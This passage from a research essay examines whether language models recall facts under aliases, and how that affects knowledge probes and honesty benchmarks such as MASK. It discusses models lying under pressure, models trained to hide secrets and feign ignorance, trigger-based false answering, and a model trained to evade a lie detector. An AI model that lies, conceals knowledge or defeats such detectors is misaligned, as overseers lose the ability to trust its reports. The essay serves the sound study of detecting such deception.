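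*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares similar possibilities using prompts that describe objects spread over seven boxes. It uses some probes to look for every object's location in the activations at the end of the question, and others to look for only the contents of the box the question asks about. If a model works out only the contents of that box, a reporter could translate those activations perfectly and still miss everything else the model could have worked out.

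### When the name doesn't reach the fact

In the SmartVault example, the predictor's activations already contain the information that someone tampered with the camera when the reporter reads them. In factual recall, the information may never reach the activations. Guetta's occupation may be stored in the weights, but if the name "Jack Back" doesn't retrieve it, even an honest reporter can't find it in the activations.

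The obvious remedy is to ask under several names. In Nishida and colleagues' pilot with Pythia-12B, the model was right under at least one of the two names in 7,714 comparisons. The table shows how many of these a tester would find with each choice of names:

| Names used | Comparisons with a right answer | Share of 7,714 |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical name only | 7,106 | 92.1% |
| Alias only | 4,893 | 63.4% |
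| Both | 7,714 | 100% |

Using only the canonical name would miss 608 right answers, and using only the alias would miss 2,821. Using both recovers 100% by definition, because the total includes only questions the model answered correctly with at least one of the two names. A third name might have produced a right answer in some of the 6,775 comparisons where both failed.

However, each extra name also gives the model another chance to guess correctly. The model was wrong under the canonical name in 7,383 comparisons, and in 608 of these it was right under the alias. Suppose that when it can't recall a fact under the alias, it guesses correctly 5% of the time. If x is the number of facts it recalls under the alias, then x + 0.05(7,383 − x) = 608, so x is about 251. More than half of the gain from the second name would be luck. If the correct canonical answers were all recalled, not guessed,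 the canonical name alone would have found 96.6% of what the model could recall, instead of 92.1%. At a guessing rate of 8.2%, all 608 would be luck. The real rate is unknown, but it may be lower in these cases, because a default answer that was wrong under the canonical name will usually be wrong under the alias too.

Yes-or-no questions make the problem much worse. A model that knows nothing and guesses at random each time has a 75% chance of at least one right answer with two names and a 97% chance with five. A tester could require five correct answers to reworded questions under the same name. If the guesses were independent, the chance that any of five names passes would fall to about 15%. In practice it would fall less, because a model tends to repeat its default answer when the wording changes. The stricter test would also miss some facts that the model has stored but can recall only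 with certain wordings.

### Probes and Contrast-Consistent Search

A probe reads a model's activations, so it may detect a fact that the model doesn't state. But a probe trained only on sentences with canonical names may learn to separate true from false claims only for those names. A test on new sentences with canonical names wouldn't reveal this. When such a probe fails on aliases, a tester can train another on sentences that use aliases and test it on entities that neither probe has seen. If the new probe works, the activations contained the information but the old probe couldn't detect it. If it also fails, the model probably didn't retrieve the facts from the aliases.

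Training an ordinary probe requires knowing which claims are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided this with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one version with the answer "Yes", x⁺, and another with the answer "No", x⁻, and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activation for each kind of answer, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability p of being true, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

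L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero. The confidence loss alone isn't enough either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving both the claim and its negation a probability of zero.

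Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards particular answers. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a model's activations can indicate the truth more accurately than its answers do. But CCS's loss doesn't determine which side of the probe's scale means "Yes", so for simplicity Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and reported the better one.

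Later work, including *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), questioned whether CCS finds knowledge at all. A probe can make both losses zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain a familiar name. It only has to mark "Yes" as true whenever the question has the property and "No" as true whenever it doesn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that, once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it may pick out the next most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge.

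CCS also compares each claim only with its own negation. Suppose a probe gives "David Guetta is a DJ" a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05, but gives "Jack Back is a DJ" 0.10 and its negation 0.90. Both pairs are consistent, and the confidence losses are only 0.0025 and 0.01. The training would therefore not push the probabilities of the two claims closer together, even though both claims are about the same man.

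### Requiring the same probability under both names

One could add a third loss that requires a claim to have the same probability under co-referring names. What follows is analysis of that idea, not a published result. For a property F and two names a and b, the new loss would be

L_names = [p(Fa) − p(Fb)]².

In the Guetta example, this loss is (0.95 − 0.10)² = 0.7225, far more than the other losses. The loss seems right if beliefs are about entities themselves, because "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" then express one proposition, which can have only one probability. But even on Salmon's view, a believer can assent to the proposition under one name and not under the other, and a probe that reads the activations after a name may be measuring that assent.

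On Frege's view, the loss is wrong whenever the model doesn't know that the two names refer to the same thing. For Lois Lane, it would require a probe to report equal confidence that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent can. The probe would then either credit her with a belief she lacks or miss one she has. People would also have to supply the pairs of names, perhaps from Wikipedia's redirects. The loss would then push the probe towards the answers of someone who knows those identities, much as a human simulator outputs what people believe.

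Training a probe doesn't change the model, so the loss can't put a missing fact into the activations. If the activations after "Jack Back" contain his occupation, the loss may help the probe find it. If they don't, the probe could still bring all three losses to zero by ignoring the name and marking "is a DJ" as true of everyone. Preventing this would require examples in which the same claim is true of one person and false of another, and choosing them would require knowing some of the right answers.

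A weaker requirement suits a thinker who may not know the identity:

|p(Fa) − p(Fb)| ≤ 1 − p(a is b).

This follows from the rules of probability if the model can be uncertain whether the two names refer to the same man. If they do, Fa and Fb are both true or both false, so the gap between their probabilities can be no larger than the probability that the names refer to two men. A gap of 0.85 is acceptable if the model gives the identity a probability of at most 0.15. If it gives the identity a probability of 0.9, the gap should be no more than 0.1. This version penalises a model that fails to use an identity it accepts, but not one that has never learned it.

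This check requires a good measure of whether the model accepts that two names refer to the same entity, and Pythia-12B's yes-or-no answers are too unreliable for that. In Nishida and colleagues' identity test, which had two false pairs for every true one, about 63% of the pairs the model affirmed were false. A tester who relied on these answers would often require the model to assign the same probability to claims about different entities.

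### Probes that bind a name to an attribute

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read whole claims from a model's activations. Given a text about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist, their method should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It works in two steps:

1. Separate probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Each probe chooses from a fixed list or reports that nothing on its list is there.
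2. For each country, occupation or food, the method chooses the name whose activation is most strongly bound to it. It measures this in a part of the activations that records which things in the text go together and is largely separate from the part that records which words they are.

The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations, using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. The probes did almost as well as asking the model directly. They described the text more faithfully than the model's answers did when the text contained misleading instructions, when the model had been trained to answer falsely in response to a trigger, and when gender stereotypes influenced it. A direct translator would also need to report what the model has represented when its answers are wrong.

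But every person in these tests has only one name, and the facts come from the prompt, not from the model's memory. A name missing from the name probe's list could cause an error. Suppose a text says that Jack Back lives in France and Laura lives in Peru, but the list includes only "Laura". The method must match each country with a name it has detected, so it would report that Laura lives in both. Adding "Jack Back" to the list would fix this, but the method would then report facts about Jack Back and David Guetta, who are the same person, as if they were about two people.

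Chalmers calls the method "highly regimented" but suggestive. The method might also help test whether a model connects two names in a text. A researcher could state that Jack Back is David Guetta, give Back's country and Guetta's occupation, and check whether the model binds both facts equally strongly to each name. If it does, the model has connected the names within that text, whether or not its weights connect them.

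### Withheld facts and word-based readouts

A model may also retrieve a fact from a name and then withhold it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use secret information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender. After confirming that each model could use its secret, the researchers gave the results of various elicitation methods to another language model, which had to guess the secret. Methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs worked best, though methods that read its activations also helped.

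None of these secrets concerned an entity with several names. If a question uses an alias, a method that overcomes a model's reluctance may still fail because the model doesn't retrieve the fact from that name. A method that mentions "David Guetta" may succeed just because the model retrieves the fact more easily from that name. To compare elicitation methods fairly, a tester would have to use the same names with each.

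Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words. The lens has one direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers found these directions by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the model's current and later output, then averaging the effects over a thousand texts. The lens ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to output them. It often finds concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when a model recognised that it was being tested, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional".

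The lens could help find facts that a model has retrieved but doesn't state. If it showed "DJ" after "Jack Back", the model would have retrieved an occupation for that name, even if it then answered "actor". But "DJ" wouldn't show that the model had identified Jack Back as Guetta, because the word fits thousands of people. A full name would be more specific, but it often takes several tokens, and the basic lens reads only single ones, though the paper describes extensions to longer phrases. Even an exact name may not show which thing the model has identified, because the lens has the same direction for "Paris" the city, the prince of Troy and the hotel heiress.

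Features that researchers find without tying them to particular words may come closer to representing entities, but they can be imprecise. Chalmers notes that the Golden Gate Bridge feature can also respond to other bridges.

Researchers can test whether a word on the lens stands for an entity by changing the activation. They use the lens to swap how strongly the activation points towards two words, leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose "Paris" appears on the lens after "the City of Light", and a researcher swaps it with "Rome". If the model then gives Rome's river, country and mayor, "Paris" represented the city. If the swap changes only which city's name the model writes, and the model still answers "the Seine" when asked about the river, the lens had found little more than the word.

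## What name-dependence means for honesty evaluations

When Pythia-12B answers that Jack Back is an actor, its answer is false, but it may be a mistake rather than a lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. An agent who thinks Guetta has retired and tells a promoter that he still performs is lying, even if Guetta does still perform. To test a model's honesty, a tester has to find out what the model believes and compare that with what it states. Either finding may depend on the name in the question.

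In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish lying from inaccuracy. A model lies when it states something that differs from what it believes, intending someone to believe the statement. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. They argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy, so a model can seem more honest just because it has learned more facts.

### How MASK looks for lies

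MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement. In an example that *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reprints, the model plays a customer service representative who must protect Apple's image, and a customer asks whether investigators have linked Apple to forced labour.
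2. Neutral prompts ask for the model's belief. The tester puts the main question three times and, if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, adds two related questions.
3. Another language model reads the answers and works out what each one implies about the proposition.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief. A clear statement that contradicts a consistent belief counts as a lie. If the model evades the pressured question, or its neutral answers conflict, the result doesn't count as a lie.

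The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time. They write scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, and treat any contradiction as a lie without checking the model's intent in each case. Names are therefore a potential problem, because failed recall can also produce a contradiction.

Among the ten leading models that Ren and colleagues highlight, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

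The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a lack of clear beliefs can raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of examples and scored 86.9, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4. But it was openly honest in only 13.9%, and in the other 73% it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models on the private examples, notes this effect and puts evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25–35% of responses.

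Some models have since scored much higher. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers also use the benchmark in their safety policies. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises xAI for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% when its own threshold was 50%.

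### Whether a model that has a fact will use it

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues defend the idea that models have beliefs. They cite Meng and colleagues' editing experiments as evidence that once a model encodes a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, it consistently recalls and uses that fact across prompts. They also found that larger models pass MASK's consistency checks more often.

This is too strong as a general claim about recall. Pythia-12B often failed to recall under an alias what it had recalled under the canonical name. The results of the editing experiments are also mixed, since a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome didn't name the tower when a prompt started from Rome.

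MASK needs only the weaker assumption that a model can still recall under pressure what it recalled when answering neutral questions. The consistency check doesn't establish even this, because a model whose recall depends entirely on the name will pass if every neutral question uses the same name. Asking the main question three times can't reveal this dependence.

MASK usually keeps names the same in its pressure prompts and neutral questions, but not always. People wrote the pressure prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a proposition from each prompt and neutral questions from each proposition. The description of the quality checks doesn't mention names. In a record that Inspect Evals' *MASK* reproduces, the neutral questions spell a man's first name "Jeffrey", while the user's question in the pressure prompt spells it "Jeffery". This mismatch is unlikely to matter much, because the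 instructions at the start of the pressure prompt also use the usual spelling. One record doesn't show how common mismatches are.

In the same record, the main neutral question also invites the model to reason before answering, but the pressured question allows only "yes" or "no". A model might need to write down that Jack Back is David Guetta before it can recall his occupation. Unless it reasons privately before answering, it could do this only for the neutral question. So even with matching names, a contradiction might come from failed recall.

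Failed recall matters less when the prompt supplies the facts, as it does in 274 of the 1,000 public examples. These examples have no neutral questions because the model can read the facts in its instructions.

### When the two prompts use different names

Suppose a tester asked neutral questions using canonical names and pressured questions using aliases, and the pressure had no effect. A model that lost facts under aliases as often as Pythia-12B did in Nishida and colleagues' pilot would still contradict about 40% of its correct beliefs, without any intent to deceive.

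A model could even be counted as lying when it answers correctly. MASK defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's elicited belief. Pythia-12B answered correctly about Pepillo II's sport but wrongly when asked under his canonical name, so if its belief were elicited under the canonical name, the correct answer would count as a lie.

The 40% figure comes from open questions, where a model that can't recall the answer will usually give a wrong one. MASK also includes yes-or-no questions. If the model guessed at random on these whenever recall failed, half its guesses would match its belief, and the share wrongly counted as lies would fall to about 20%. Newer models should also lose fewer facts than Pythia-12B did when an alias replaces the usual name.

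Even so, failed recall could put models in the wrong order. Let r be the share of facts that a model can't recall under the alias, and l the share of the remaining facts that it lies about. If failed recall always produces a different answer, the share of beliefs that the model contradicts is

c = r + (1 − r)l.

The table applies this to three imaginary models:

| Model | Facts lost under the alias (r) | Lies about facts it recalls (l) | Apparent lies (c) |
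|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| E | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| F | 10% | 30% | 37% |

Model D lies far less readily than Model F but appears to lie more. If the names matched and recall never failed, the test would give 5% for D and 30% for both E and F.

Small error rates matter more as honesty scores approach 100%. Mythos Preview's score leaves 4.6% of examples as apparent lies. If failed recall caused a contradiction in 1% of examples, it would account for more than a fifth of those apparent lies. Ren and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if the model contradicts its belief in any run. If failed recall independently caused a contradiction in 5% of runs, an honest model would appear to lie on about 40% of examples (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

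Mismatched names can also hide a real lie. Suppose a tester elicits the belief under "Jack Back", and the model answers "actor" every time because that is its default for unfamiliar people. The pressure prompt then uses "David Guetta" and gives the model a reason to pass him off as an actor. The model recalls that he is a DJ but answers "actor". This matches the recorded belief, so MASK would score it as honest. If the answers about "Jack Back" had varied, MASK would record no belief and still find no lie.

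A tester who knows about name-dependent recall can make the same error by excusing every contradiction that involves an alias. For every 100 facts, this would excuse 40 recall failures by Model E, but also 18 real lies.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use one name throughout. Liars' Bench, another set of honesty tests, comes close to this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) says that Liars' Bench labels a reply a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. Both answers concern the same statement, so the name stays the same.

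If an honesty test uses only one name for an entity, its result covers only that name. A model might be honest about a company under its usual name and lie about it under a trading name, and a test limited to canonical names would miss this. The tester can repeat the whole test under each name, including the neutral questions, but this multiplies the number of model calls. According to Inspect Evals, MASK averages 8.9 calls per example, so testing five names would take about 44.

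Alternatively, the tester can keep different names and ask whether the model accepts that they refer to the same entity. If it does, ignorance of the identity can't explain a contradiction. But the model might still have failed to use the identity, as several models did when they wrote letters recommending a generic drug over the brand-name version of the same drug. The tester also has to ask in a separate conversation, because asking alongside the pressure prompt could lead the model to connect the names. A model with a reason to lie about Jack Back's occupation may also have the same reason to deny that he is Guetta.

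The strictest remedy is to score only beliefs that hold across names. In the pilot, about 60% of the correct canonical answers would pass this filter. If a model contradicts one of these beliefs, that is better evidence of a lie, because the model has shown that it can recall the fact under both names. However, the filter will tend to remove obscure people and rare aliases, and it will remove different examples for different models, so their scores may no longer be comparable. A model could also avoid being scored on a belief by answering neutral questions about it inconsistently.

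The tester should report how many cases the filter removed. Suppose it removes 400 of 1,000 examples and the model lies in 60 of the other 600. The lie rate is 10% among the scored examples. Across all 1,000, it would be 6% if the removed cases were all honest and 46% if they were all lies. Ren and colleagues made a related adjustment by excluding examples where a model had no consistent belief. Larger models still scored as less honest, though the correlation was weaker.

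Using one name throughout seems the best default, because it prevents the error instead of correcting for it afterwards. The other remedies are more useful when a tester wants to know how a model behaves as names change.

### What each view would count as a lie

Suppose a model answers "DJ" for David Guetta and then tells a promoter that Jack Back isn't a DJ. On Salmon's view, the model has denied something it believes, but that can't be enough to make it a liar, because Lois Lane does the same when she sincerely says that Clark Kent can't fly. A supporter of this view should therefore say that a model lies only if it assents to the proposition under the same guise it uses to deny it.

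This result follows more directly on Frege's view. The thought that Jack Back is a DJ is different from the thought that David Guetta is a DJ, and the model lies only if it believes the first.

A model that has only associations between words has no beliefs, and Ren and colleagues accept that such a model couldn't lie under their definition. MASK would then measure how far pressure changes the model's answers, which is still worth knowing if people rely on those answers. A sceptic who accepts that models can have beliefs about names would count the denial as a lie if the model believes that the person called "Jack Back" is a DJ.

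If belief comes in degrees, whether a denial is a lie depends on the model's confidence in that context. If the model gives "Jack Back is a DJ" a probability of 10%, its denial is sincere, even if it gives "David Guetta is a DJ" 95%. If it gives both sentences 95%, the denial is clearly a lie. At 52.5%, a flat denial overstates the model's confidence, but it would be hard to call it a lie.

So on every view that allows models to lie, whether a model is lying depends on what it believes under the name it is using. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, adopt a similar rule for contexts in general, requiring that a model know it is lying in the context where it lies. They note that some earlier work counts a model as lying if it holds the contradictory belief in any context. Applied to names, that broader rule could count every failure to recall a fact under an alias as a lie.

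### When a model claims not to know

A harder case is a model that answers "I don't know" when asked about Jack Back's occupation. MASK doesn't count this as a lie, because it tests for false statements about the proposition, not withheld information. But "I don't know" is also a claim about the model itself, and it is a lie if the model has recalled the answer. On Salmon's view, the claim can also be false but sincere, since the model may believe that this man is a DJ without being able to tell that it does.

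A model's behaviour sometimes reveals that it is concealing knowledge. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that its user was female but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. It still used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. If a model claims not to know what Jack Back does but keeps recommending nightclubs for his next booking, it has probably recalled something about him. A tester can also keep the alias and remove the reason for concealment. If the model then answers "DJ", it can recall his occupation under that name.

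If a model claims ignorance every time it is asked the occupation of Jack Back (David Guetta's pseudonym), its behaviour fits both failed recall and consistent concealment. A correct answer under "David Guetta" makes concealment less likely, because a model concealing his occupation would presumably do so under both names. But the model might be concealing something else, such as who is behind a pseudonym, and could then answer freely about Guetta and still feign ignorance about Jack Back.

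The model's activations could help show whether it retrieved the fact. A researcher could probe for "DJ" in the activations after "Jack Back", after an invented name, and after aliases of people in other jobs. If the occupation appears only after "Jack Back", and changing it in the activations alters the model's other answers about Jack Back, then the model had the fact available when it claimed ignorance. That would favour concealment, though a model can also retrieve a fact and fail to use it. If the occupation doesn't appear, failed recall is more likely, but the probe may have missed it.

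Showing that a model means to deceive is harder. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reported that their probes failed on negated sentences. They also argued that even if models have beliefs, a probe may detect some other property that accompanies truth in its training examples. Such a probe might treat an unfamiliar alias as a sign of falsehood.

Later detectors have similar trouble. Cooney and colleagues tested three that use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector detects and the share of honest answers it classifies as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when models had learned to lie during training. A fourth detector, a language model that read the models'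 written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

Assigning a model a role can also mislead lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and found that many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. MASK's pressure prompts also often assign a role. A model may also learn to defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this by training a model to evade the paper's own method of reading concealed knowledge.

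Cooney and colleagues point out that testing such detectors is also circular. To know whether a detector has found a lie, researchers must already have shown by some other means that the model believes the opposite of what it says. For aliases, they could partly address this by controlling what models learn. They could teach one model an invented person's occupation under two names and train it to claim ignorance under the second, then teach another model the occupation under only the first name, without linking the two names. Both models would answer "I don't know" under the second name, but only the first model would have learned the fact under it. A detector that could tell such models apart for new people and new names would be measuring something relevant. Researchers would still need to check that the first model uses the occupation in other tasks under the second name, because its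 training might have taught it to output "I don't know" automatically, without concealing a belief.
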